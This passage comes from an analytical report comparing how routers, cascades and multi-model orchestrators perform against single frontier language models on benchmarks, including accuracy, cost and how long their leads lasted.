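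Leaving out these datasets can hide a large difference in performance. Suppose a router over small models and a frontier model both average 70% on the 15 remaining datasets, but on the six missing ones the router averages 5% and the frontier model 50%. Over all 21, the router would average 51% and the frontier model 64%. The Avengers datasets also leave out SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, although LLMRouterBench includes both.

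### Why routers miss answers that their members know

Routers leave most of the possible improvement unused. In the Avengers test, an oracle would have scored 83.7%, 13 points above the router. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which no router could predict, but LLMRouterBench also found a more systematic weakness. The Avengers router was right on only 24.6% of the questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, and EmbedLLM, a router with a trained network, was right on 23.2%. Picking a model at random would have been right on at most 15%. These questions made up 11.9% of the test, so answering them all correctly would have raised Avengers' overall accuracy by nine points.

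A router that clusters questions can hardly avoid this failure. It chooses the model that did best on similar questions, but a question that only a generally weaker model can answer may look just like the others in its cluster. Smaller clusters would help only if such questions resembled one another, and each cluster would have less data for ranking the models.

Chen tested whether stronger routing methods could find these questions in a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, an oracle would have gained 4.4 points over the best member, which was right 92.3% of the time. Chen measured how much of the possible gain four routers achieved:

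| Router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model using word frequencies and the subject | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a short description of each model's strengths | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees predicting whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier predicting the best model directly | −127% |

A negative share means the router did worse than its best member, and the last router lost more than an oracle could have gained. GPT-5-mini scored exactly zero because it sent every question to its best member. Even the 9% could be luck, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −67% to 50%.

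Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, a question's wording contains little information about which one will be right. This fits the success of Avengers, whose members had such different specialities that the subject of a question was often enough to choose between them. Chen's best models were good at nearly everything in the test, so the subject was much less useful. The evidence is limited, though, because Chen trained no routers on the larger 67-model pool and used only a few hundred questions. A company with millions of graded answers might find patterns that Chen's routers couldn't.

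Frontier models still have different strengths on harder work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, August 2026) estimates how much a router could gain from these differences. It uses six models' scores on 14 benchmarks from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6, rescaled so that the best score on each benchmark is 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best single model, averaged 97.6 on this scale. A router that always chose the best model for each benchmark would score 100 by definition, a gain of 2.4 points.

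Much of this gain probably comes from one benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%, which gives Sol 81 on the rescaled measure. If SWE-bench Pro is one of the 14, as seems likely, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.4 points. A router with just Sol and Fable 5 would get the whole gain, so the cheaper models add nothing to the best possible accuracy. They also save little money. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best on each benchmark would still cost 95% as much as always choosing the best.

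A router that chose well within a benchmark could gain more than 2.4 points. However, the calculation takes the type of task as known, while a real router would have to work it out from the request. The scores come from a table that OpenAI published to launch its own model, and a different selection of benchmarks could make Sol look more or less dominant.

### Routers on unfamiliar questions

The Avengers routers and those in LLMRouterBench were tested on questions from the same datasets they had learned from. In practice, users ask questions that resemble no stored dataset. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) better reflects this situation. The researchers trained nine academic routers on the data the routers' developers had used, then tested them and three commercial systems on about 8,400 questions in 44 subject categories.

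GPT-5 came first with 74.0% accuracy. The next best, Microsoft's Azure router, scored 68.1%, although it could send questions to GPT-5 models. The router cost $0.54 per 1,000 questions, while GPT-5 cost $14.02, about 26 times as much.

Lu and colleagues also tested many of the component models alone, which makes it possible to compare routers with their best members:

| Router | Strongest member tested alone | Member alone | Router | Router's cost per 1,000 questions |
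|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7% | 67.2% | $2.06 |
| MIRT-BERT | DeepSeek-Chat | 66.9% | 66.9% | $0.15 |
| NIRT-BERT | DeepSeek-Chat | 66.9% | 62.0% | $0.69 |
| MLP | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 61.9% | 61.6% | $4.83 |
| GraphRouter | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.6% | 57.0% | $0.34 |
| RouteLLM | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 47.0% | $0.27 |
| RouterDC | Dolphin 2.9 (8 billion parameters) | 32.4% | 32.0% | $0.07 |

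None of these routers beat its best member. The paper's leaderboard gives somewhat different accuracies, with RouteLLM at 62.2% and GraphRouter at 60.7%. On that leaderboard, the largest gain over a best member is only 1.1 points, by RouterDC. RouterDC is the only one of the seven whose members all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, like those in Avengers. It scored less than half as much as GPT-5, and its members are older and weaker than the Avengers models.

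RouteLLM's 47.0% equals the score of Mixtral 8x7B, the weaker of its two models, so at that setting it must have sent almost every question to Mixtral. It also scored perfectly on robustness, which measures how often a router keeps its choice when someone rewords the question or adds typing errors. That score doesn't demonstrate skill, because any router that always picks the same model would get it.

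Other routers often chose a different model when a question was reworded. The commercial router Not Diamond did so for 44% of questions, and vLLM's router for 65%. Lu and colleagues deliberately made the rewording severe, so ordinary users' rewording would probably change the choice less often. But if the meaning stays the same, a change of model suggests that the router was responding to the question's style rather than its content.

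Cheap routers did as well as GPT-5 on easy questions. MIRT-BERT got 95.9% of them right and GPT-5 got 95.1%, but MIRT-BERT cost about a sixtieth as much. On hard questions, GPT-5 scored 27.5% and MIRT-BERT 7.1%. The size of that gap is partly due to how the test defines a hard question. Lu and colleagues called a question hard if at most four of 42 models could answer it, and they took those models from the routers' own pools.

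The routers also had mixed results on cost. CARROT and vLLM's router each cost about 35% less than the best model available to them and lost less than 2% of that model's accuracy. Not Diamond cost 71% more than its best available model and was only 87% as accurate.

GPT-5 has a built-in router. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI said the router chooses between a fast, efficient model for most questions and a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type and complexity of the conversation. This design can save computation and time, but on questions where the reasoning model is better, the router can at most match it. RouterArena's results don't show how well the router chooses, because its GPT-5 entry and the single model it lists as gpt-5 both scored 74.0%. The test may have reached only one of GPT-5's two models.

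Sending a hard question to the wrong model could greatly reduce the chance of a correct answer. In the Avengers-Pro test, GPT-5-chat scored 7.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and GPT-5-medium scored 26.2%. If the two models behind the built-in router differ by as much, a user whose hard question goes to the fast model loses most of the benefit of the frontier model.

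## Do cascades match frontier quality or mainly lower its price?

A router chooses a model based only on the wording of the question, which often isn't enough to tell which model will be right. A cascade has more information because a cheap model answers first, and software scores that answer to determine whether to call a stronger model.

The software can also get this score by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, or by running the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. AutoMix, an early cascade, has the small model check its own answer. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a router then accepts the answer or passes the question to a larger model, using a method designed for decisions under uncertainty.

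If an answer scores below a threshold, the software sends the question to a larger model. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but increases spending on replacing answers that were already right.

### The arithmetic of escalation

Let *e* be the share of questions that the software escalates. Every question costs one cheap call, and the escalated ones also cost a frontier call:

average cost = cheap price + *e* × frontier price

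accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy of kept answers + *e* × accuracy of the frontier model on escalated questions

Suppose a call to the cheap model costs 1 unit, a call to the frontier model costs 20, and the software escalates 30% of questions to the frontier model. The average cost per question is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units. If the cheap model is right on 95% of the questions it keeps and the frontier model is right on 75% of the escalated ones, the overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%.

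The frontier model does worse on the escalated questions because they tend to be hard for every model. If it would get 90% of all the questions right by itself, the cascade is one point less accurate and costs about a third as much.

On escalated questions, the cascade returns the frontier model's answer, so it can't do better there than the frontier model. It can beat the frontier model overall only if the cheap model is more accurate on the questions that aren't escalated. In the example, the frontier model would get 96.4% of those right and the cheap model gets 95%, which accounts for the point of accuracy the cascade loses to the frontier model.

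### When the confidence signal gets worse

If the cheap model in the example is right on 80% of all questions, it gets 200 out of 1,000 wrong. The software escalates 300 questions, including 165 of those 200. It keeps the other 35 wrong answers and adds the cost of replacing 135 right ones.

If the confidence score were random, the same 300 frontier calls would raise accuracy only to 83%. To reach 89%, the software would have to escalate 90% of questions, at an average cost of 19. The frontier model alone costs 20 and is more accurate.

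| Confidence signal | Accuracy at an average cost of 7 | Average cost of reaching 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Works on all questions | 89% | 7 |
| Works on half the questions, random on the rest | 86% | 13 |
| Random on all questions | 83% | 19 |

The middle row assumes that the software can tell the two halves apart, for example by subject, and that it escalates 30% of one half and 90% of the other.

Chen, who measured all-wrong rates across 67 models, also tested this effect on a real cascade. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the agreement among its answers served as the confidence score. Its most common answer was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model. The score's AUC was 0.899, so a randomly chosen right answer would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

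With this signal, the cascade was 12.1 points more accurate than escalating questions at random on the same budget. When Chen added random noise to the score until the AUC fell to 0.510, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points. Without the noise, the advantage was still 11.4 points when Chen set the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another, so the original result wasn't just from fitting the threshold to the test questions.

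Even a score that predicts the cheap model's mistakes well can be a poor guide to escalation. If it mostly measures how hard a question is, it will send the stronger model many questions that both models get wrong. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this. In a cascade of two models, the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

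*a*(1 − *a*)(*A* − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(*B* − ½).

Here *a* and *b* are the accuracies of the cheap and the stronger model. *A* is the score's AUC for predicting whether the cheap model is right, and *B* is its AUC for predicting whether the stronger model is right. If *a* = 80%, *b* = 90% and *A* = 0.9, the gain is 4.6 points when *B* = 0.7 and 2.8 points when *B* = 0.9.

Bouchard also simulated scores that predicted the first model's errors with a constant AUC of 0.90 but depended increasingly on how hard a question was for both models. As that dependence grew, the gain over random escalation on competition mathematics fell from 3.9 points to −1.1. A developer should therefore check how often the stronger model corrects the escalated answers, as well as how often the first model got them wrong.

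In Bouchard's tests with eight models and five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model affordable on the same budget, even though real confidence scores had AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.80. On most budgets, that single model was not the strongest in the pool, so the result shows that cascades gave better value for money, not that they were more accurate than the strongest model. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points on average, and usually nothing.

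### FrugalGPT in 2023 and 2026

The best-known claim for cascades is from *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which reported that a cascade could match GPT-4, then the leading model, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat its accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

FrugalGPT's main example is a cascade that reads financial headlines and classifies the movement of the gold price as up, down, neutral or none. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered first. A small trained model, DistilBERT, scored each answer, and the software accepted any that scored above 0.96. The remaining headlines went to a second cheap model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and those whose answers fell short went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could exceed GPT-4's accuracy because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of all the headlines.

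The journal version of *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) reports that the cascade passed 16.6% of the headlines to GPT-4. If those headlines were of typical length, GPT-4 accounted for more than four fifths of the cascade's cost.

The three tasks in the 2023 paper were classifying headlines, recognising sentences in legal texts that overrule earlier cases, and answering questions about a passage. All three had short answers, which are easy to score, especially when the developer has thousands of labelled examples from the same source.

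FrugalGPT did less well when Huang and colleagues retested it in August 2026 with 13 newer models on ten benchmarks, including difficult science, programming and tool use. It still slightly beat GPT-5, the best single model in the pool, averaging 66.4% to GPT-5's 65.1%, but it cost almost exactly the same, so the earlier large saving was gone. On harder academic questions it scored lower than GPT-5, with 81.7% against 88.3% on GPQA and 22.7% against 26.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Huang and colleagues were testing FrugalGPT as a rival to their own system. They report only one setting for FrugalGPT, and another might have cost less.

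### Cascades that grade students

Cascades can still save a lot of money on a narrow task. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested them at Khan Academy, an online education organisation. The models judged whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed that the student understood a mathematical idea. Human experts had already judged all 2,100 cases. Each small model gave a verdict and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

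The table measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Small and large model | Escalated | Saving over the large model | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 76% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 49% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
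| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 81% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

All three cascades agreed with the experts slightly less than their large models did, though only the Gemini difference was statistically clear. Gemini Flash-Lite had the weakest confidence signal, with an AUC of 0.678. It gave only three different confidence values in the test, all close to 100, so the threshold could barely distinguish between its answers.

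GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, understated its confidence, so the software escalated nearly half of the cases and lost much of the possible saving. Claude Haiku alone would have been a better choice than the whole GPT cascade. It cost less than half as much ($1.64 per 1,000 decisions, compared with about $3.50), and its kappa was slightly higher, though that difference could be chance. Before building a cascade, a developer should check whether another company's cheap model is already good enough.

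The large models also did poorly on the escalated cases. Opus had a kappa of only 0.471 on the cases that Haiku escalated, though this was much better than Haiku's 0.211.

### RLCascadeRouter against GPT-5

The strongest recent claim that a cascade can beat a frontier model comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested RLCascadeRouter against FrugalGPT. An ordinary cascade calls its models in a fixed order, but after each answer RLCascadeRouter can either call any unused model or stop and return the latest answer. It can make at most three calls per question. It was trained to make these choices by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on accuracy and cost.

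Huang and colleagues avoid a separate confidence score because a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose calling another model is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. Estimating these values as −0.10 and 0, respectively, gives a total squared error of 0.04 but makes the software stop, which is the wrong choice. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.15 have a larger error, 0.045, but correctly lead the software to call the other model.

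| System | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 65.12% | 124.81 |
| Avengers-Pro | 67.84% | 135.65 |
| RLCascadeRouter, highest accuracy | 68.81% | 180.22 |
| RLCascadeRouter, cheaper setting | 67.29% | 85.41 |
| RLCascadeRouter, much cheaper setting | 59.11% | 10.64 |

At its most accurate setting, RLCascadeRouter beat GPT-5 by 3.69 points but cost 44% more. A cheaper setting looks more useful, since it beat GPT-5 by 2.17 points and cost 32% less. Huang and colleagues trained 21 versions with different priorities and apparently used the test results to pick the best combinations of accuracy and cost. A developer who had to choose a version before seeing those results might do slightly worse.

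Most of the gain over GPT-5 probably comes from knowing which model is good at which benchmark. On the software repairs of SWE-bench, GPT-5 scored 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36%. RLCascadeRouter also scored 36%, and this one benchmark accounts for about half of its lead. Using the best single model for each of the ten benchmarks would give an average of 69.1%, slightly more than RLCascadeRouter's reported score. (RLCascadeRouter's ten individual scores also average 69.1% rather than the reported 68.81%, so there is a small error somewhere in the results.)

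The software also receives a label naming the dataset each question comes from. Ordinary users' questions don't have this label, so the software's advantage could be smaller in practice. GPT-5 was a year old by the time of the test, so beating it no longer meant beating the frontier.

### What remains without the frontier model?

The share of questions that reach the strongest model varies widely. It was 16.6% in FrugalGPT's headline test and between 7% and 47% in Burleigh's. Huang and colleagues don't report the share for RLCascadeRouter, but GPT-5 was one of the three models it chose most often in a related test. RLCascadeRouter and GPT-5 had identical scores on three of the ten benchmarks, which suggests that most of the final answers there came from GPT-5.

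Sending even a small share of questions to the frontier model can matter a great deal, because these are the questions the cheap model is least able to answer. Without the frontier model, the cascade in the worked example falls from 89% to the cheap model's 80%. If the developer replaced the frontier model with a mid-priced one that costs 5 per call and gets 60% of the escalated questions right, accuracy would be 84.5% at an average cost of 2.5. That may be good value, but it is well below the frontier model's 90%.

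Chen tried a similar replacement, using Mistral Large instead of Opus 4.8 as the stronger model. The cascade with Opus could cost less per correct answer than Opus alone for some required levels of accuracy, but this advantage disappeared with Mistral Large. Chen calls the result only suggestive, because Mistral Large is cheaper as well as weaker, which leaves less money to save.

Huang and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 and two open-weight reasoning models in their pool. After retraining, the average score rose slightly, from 59.3% to 60.6% (on a different scale from the main results), while the cost roughly doubled. But one of the replacements was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, so the experiment shows only that the system can do without GPT-5, not without frontier models altogether.

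The individual models' scores give a rough estimate of how well a pool without frontier models could do. Eight of the 13 models are open-weight, and the best of them averaged 56.3% alone. Using the best open-weight model for each benchmark would raise the average to 63.2%, two points below GPT-5. Choosing the models by their test scores makes this estimate slightly optimistic, but a good cascade might gain a little more by choosing a model for each question.

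The open-weight models come close to GPT-5 on average because they lead it on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and factual recall. On others, they trail it by much more than the average gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best open-weight score is 17.0%, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5. On the tool-use benchmark, it is 51.2%, compared with 69.1%.

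## Have combined systems led the hardest benchmarks, and for how long?

Developers build most cascades to save money, but some spend far more than one model costs, hoping to beat any model working alone. The clearest test of this approach is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, because the foundation ARC Prize runs the leading systems itself on puzzles it keeps hidden. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The system has two guesses to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize tested the puzzles on people, at least two solved each one.

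### Two records on ARC-AGI-2

In early December 2025, the best commercial model on the hidden puzzles was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). The startup Poetiq scored 54% with a system that runs one frontier model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a loop. The loop generates a solution, then criticises, refines and verifies it (Tom's Guide, *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*). Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without the loop (TechTalks, *Beyond raw intelligence*, 2025). Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call such refinement loops the defining theme of 2025.

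The puzzles suit a loop because each comes with worked examples, so software can test a proposed rule on them before submitting an answer. This check is imperfect, since a rule can fit every example and still fail on the new grid.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, available by mid-December, removed most of the advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% for $15.72 per puzzle, while Poetiq's system cost $30.57. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90, a sixteenth of Poetiq's cost. Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its loop and claimed 75%, but according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, this was not on the hidden puzzles.

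The next verified record came from an independent researcher. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, combined three frontier models:

1. Software requests up to 29 answers to a puzzle. Eight requests present the grids as text, ten present them as an image, and eleven ask for a program that performs the transformation. GPT-5.2 writes 21 of the answers, Gemini 3 writes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 writes one. If the first eight answers largely agree, the software skips the rest.
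2. Three runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the answers, including the reasoning, and names the two grids most likely to be right. A judge may also write a new grid.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for Land's system, at $38.99 per puzzle. The system scored 18.7 points above GPT-5.2 Pro and cost about 20 times as much as the ordinary GPT-5.2. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it with 84.6%, according to IntuitionLabs. But Land had submitted the system on 15 December, so someone with the code could have had this ability roughly two months before Deep Think offered more.

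### What produced Land's gain?

The logs from the hidden puzzles are not public, so Land analysed a separate run on 120 public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids. Using the two most common answers as the guesses would have solved 120 of the 167 grids. The judges raised this to 127, and a judge solved one more by writing its own answer, bringing the total to 128. At least one of the 29 answers was right for 144 grids.

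On one grid, twelve answers gave the same wrong solution, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges identified the treatment of the grid's edge as the main difference between the answers, and used the two guesses to cover both treatments. On another grid, all 29 answers were wrong, but a judge combined correct parts of several into a right one. Voting could not have done this, because it can only select an existing answer. This happened once in this run, and 21 other grids that no answer had solved were still unsolved after all requests had finished.

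Much of the variety seems to have come from presenting the puzzle in different ways. Of the 130 grids for which the system collected all 29 answers, only text answers solved two, only image answers solved six and only programs solved seven. The mix of models probably mattered less, because GPT-5.2 produced almost three quarters of the answers and did all the judging. Land also tried a mixed panel of judges, which did worse than three runs of GPT-5.2.

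Opus and Gemini solved some puzzles that GPT-5.2 missed. But a full run costs about $2,400, and Land never paid for one with GPT-5.2 alone. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the 18.7 points depended on using models from three companies.

### A small model in charge of larger ones

The model that directs a composite can be much weaker than the models it calls. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a project of NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Orchestrator to manage a pool that includes GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and several open-weight models. At each turn, Orchestrator reasons about the task and makes one call, which can be a web search, code to run or a query to another model. It uses the result to plan the next call, for up to 50 turns.

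Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Only correct final answers earned a reward, and the reward was larger when the answer cost less, came faster and used the tools the user preferred. The team varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the model wouldn't learn to call the same tool every time.

They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, on FRAMES (questions that require finding and connecting several facts) and on τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks). "Tools" below means web search, code and any functions the task provides. Costs are averages over the first two tests.

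| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| Orchestrator, pool with GPT-5 | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a manager, same pool | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B with tools only | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | 19.8% | 63.5% | 46.0% | 76.2 cents |
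| Orchestrator, pool with Opus 4.1 but no GPT-5 | 22.0% | 73.8% | 48.8% | 34.8 cents |

Orchestrator beat GPT-5 by two or three points on each test, for less than a third of the cost. The cost saving is more convincing than the lead, because OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator's score. Su and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's result.

Most of Orchestrator's ability came from the pool of models it could call. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, went from 4.7% to 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam once it could call larger models, before any training in how to manage them. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. When the team replaced the pool with one that had Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, Orchestrator fell by 15 points, to just above Opus's score. On FRAMES, however, it lost only 2.5 points and beat Opus by ten, perhaps because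 searching well matters more on that test than the strength of the model.

Delegating well is also a separate skill from answering well. When GPT-5 managed the same pool, it scored only 21.2% on Humanity's Last Exam because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

### Fugu and Micro-Agent

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, turned this idea into a product in June 2026. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, both of which direct frontier models from a pool that includes Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

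The standard version, Fugu, is a router. A language model reads the request but doesn't write anything. A small added layer converts its internal state into a score for each model in the pool, and Fugu uses these scores to choose one. To train that layer, Sakana ran every model several times on problems with known answers. If *r*ⱼ is the share of runs in which model *j* succeeded, the layer learns to choose model *j* with probability

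*p*ⱼ = exp(*r*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ/*T*),

where *T* controls how strongly the best model dominates. If three models succeed in 80%, 70% and 20% of runs and *T* is 0.1, the target probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. The layer therefore learns that the second model is nearly as good as the first, which a plain label of "best" would hide. Sakana then trained Fugu on whole coding sessions, in which it chooses a model at every turn and is scored only on whether the task finally succeeds.

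Fugu Ultra gives one request to several models. It decides which model does which part and how to check and merge the results. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) lists scores on 11 benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best model in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.0% | 73.7% | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
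| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2% | 82.1% | 78.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 92.9% | 93.2% | 88.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47.2% | 50.0% | 49.8% (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5% | 95.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MRCRv2 (recall from long texts) | 86.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Average of all 11 | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.8% (best for each benchmark) |

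GPT-5.5 has the highest average of the three models in the pool, 70.5%. Fugu Ultra's average is 3.9 points higher. A user who picked the best model for each benchmark would gain 2.3 of those points, so combining the models adds about another 1.5. Standard Fugu scores slightly lower than that user would. On SWE-bench Pro it scored ten points below Opus 4.8, either because it often chose another model or because the tests used different set-ups. The scores for the three models come from the companies that make them, while Sakana tested its own systems.

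Sakana AI's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, claims that Fugu Ultra stands "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Neither model was in Fugu Ultra's pool, because export controls had made them unavailable. The claim fails on SWE-bench Pro, where Kaliaperumal reports a score of 80.0% for Fable 5, six points above Fugu Ultra. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 also led on Humanity's Last Exam.

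Early users were less impressed than the scores would suggest. The Decoder quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow". He said his usual coding tests took 30 minutes and the results fell short of Fable's. Others praised its code reviews. *Fugu blends models task by task* puts its list price at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. GPT-5.5 has the same list price, but Fugu Ultra's bill depends on how many tokens its team of models uses. One user exhausted a five-hour allowance with a single prompt. Another paid $7.32 to have it build a small game, compared with $37.85 for Opus 4.8, but preferred Opus's version.

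vLLM's *Micro-Agent* puts similar teamwork into open-source routing software. The software can escalate from a cheap model, merge a panel's answers or assign roles such as planner and verifier, and it picks among these procedures by the type of task. With only closed models in the pool, vLLM reports 92.6% on LiveCodeBench, 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond and 50.0% on Humanity's Last Exam.

These leads are tiny. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the half-point lead over Fugu Ultra amounts to one question. On Humanity's Last Exam, vLLM's list of rivals leaves out Opus 4.8, which scored 49.8% alone. A pool that mixed open and closed models scored 47.1%, above GPT-5.5's 41.4% but below Opus 4.8. vLLM also designed a procedure for each benchmark and gives no costs, so the scores may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests.

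### How long did the leads last?

| System | Score | Comparable single model at the time | Who measured the composite | Single model that overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, December 2025 | 54.0%, ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.5, 37.6% | ARC Prize | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, by 3 February 2026 |
| Land, February 2026 | 72.9%, ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | ARC Prize | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, within days |
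| Orchestrator, November 2025 | 37.1%, Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | GPT-5, 35.1% | Its developers | Several, including GPT-5.5 at 41.4%, by June 2026 |
| Fugu Ultra, June 2026 | 82.1%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5, 78.2% | Its developers | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8%, 17 days later |
| Micro-Agent, 2026 | 50.0%, Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.8, 49.8% | Its developers | Fable 5, apparently ahead from the start |

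Only the first two leads, which are also the largest, have been independently verified. In the other three cases, a gain of a few points could come from differences in prompts or test software. Orchestrator is the only system in the table controlled by a small model, and even it depends on GPT-5 for its record score.

A combined system that loses the lead to a single model can regain it, because its developer can rebuild it around the new model. IntuitionLabs lists two later systems that scored above Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, one from Confluence Lab (97.9%) and one from Imbue (95.1%). These scores deserve less weight than Land's unless ARC Prize has confirmed them on its hidden puzzles.

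### Trask's argument that networks will always win

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Andrew Trask predicts that combined systems will keep the lead permanently. Trask, a machine-learning researcher who joined DeepMind in 2017, argues that different models make different mistakes, so a well-weighted combination is nearly always more accurate than any of its members. If a company then releases a stronger model, the combination can add it and become stronger still. Trask calls this the hydra effect and compares it with the early internet, which grew more powerful with every mainframe that joined.

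He also expects networks to cost less, because a router sends each question only to the few models likely to answer it correctly, leaving most of the network's parameters idle. As evidence, he cites OpenRouter's Fusion results and his own experiment on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, in which a weighted combination scored in the low 50s, above the single models he tested.

The first step is weaker than Trask makes it sound. Models often make the same mistakes, and the voting systems described earlier frequently scored lower than their best individual model. Adding a stronger model doesn't solve this unless the system can identify which model to trust on each question.

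The hydra effect also depends on access to the new model. Fugu couldn't add Fable 5 because of export controls, and one of Trask's readers asks what would happen if companies banned customers from combining their models. A developer can also use its own unreleased models months before any outside network can call them.

Trask writes that networks of "smaller AI models" already beat every frontier system, but his recipe combines a frontier model, the next-best frontier model and the leading open-weight model. The systems in the table support his recipe but not his claim about smaller models.

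### Frontier developers can combine models too

Trask himself says that combining several versions of the same model improves accuracy, and that Opus merged with itself reached Fable's level in OpenRouter's test. A developer can therefore sell this gain using only its own models, as OpenAI already does. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra mode divides a task among several agents, all supplied by OpenAI. In OpenAI's figures, which Kaliaperumal reproduces, Ultra mode raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%, eliminating a little more than a quarter of its failures.

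Trask could reply that Sol in Ultra mode is a composite, so a composite still holds the lead. The literal claim would then be true, but it wouldn't support the conclusion that frontier companies have lost control of the frontier, because one of them owns this composite. An outsider could also combine Sol's Ultra mode with Anthropic's and Google's models. The real disagreement is over how much more that outsider would gain by mixing companies' models than each company can gain by running its own model many times.

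The available measurements suggest that combining models yields a small gain on most tasks. In OpenRouter's June test, most of the improvement came from running Opus twice rather than from adding GPT-5.5. Combining models in Fugu Ultra added about 1.5 points to what its members could already do on their best subjects. Even Kaliaperumal's perfect router gained little over Sol alone. The exception is a task where one company is far ahead, as Anthropic was on SWE-bench Pro. An outside system that can call both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has a real advantage there over OpenAI's own agents, though for software repairs alone a user could get the same result by choosing Fable.

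### Extending the frontier without replacing it

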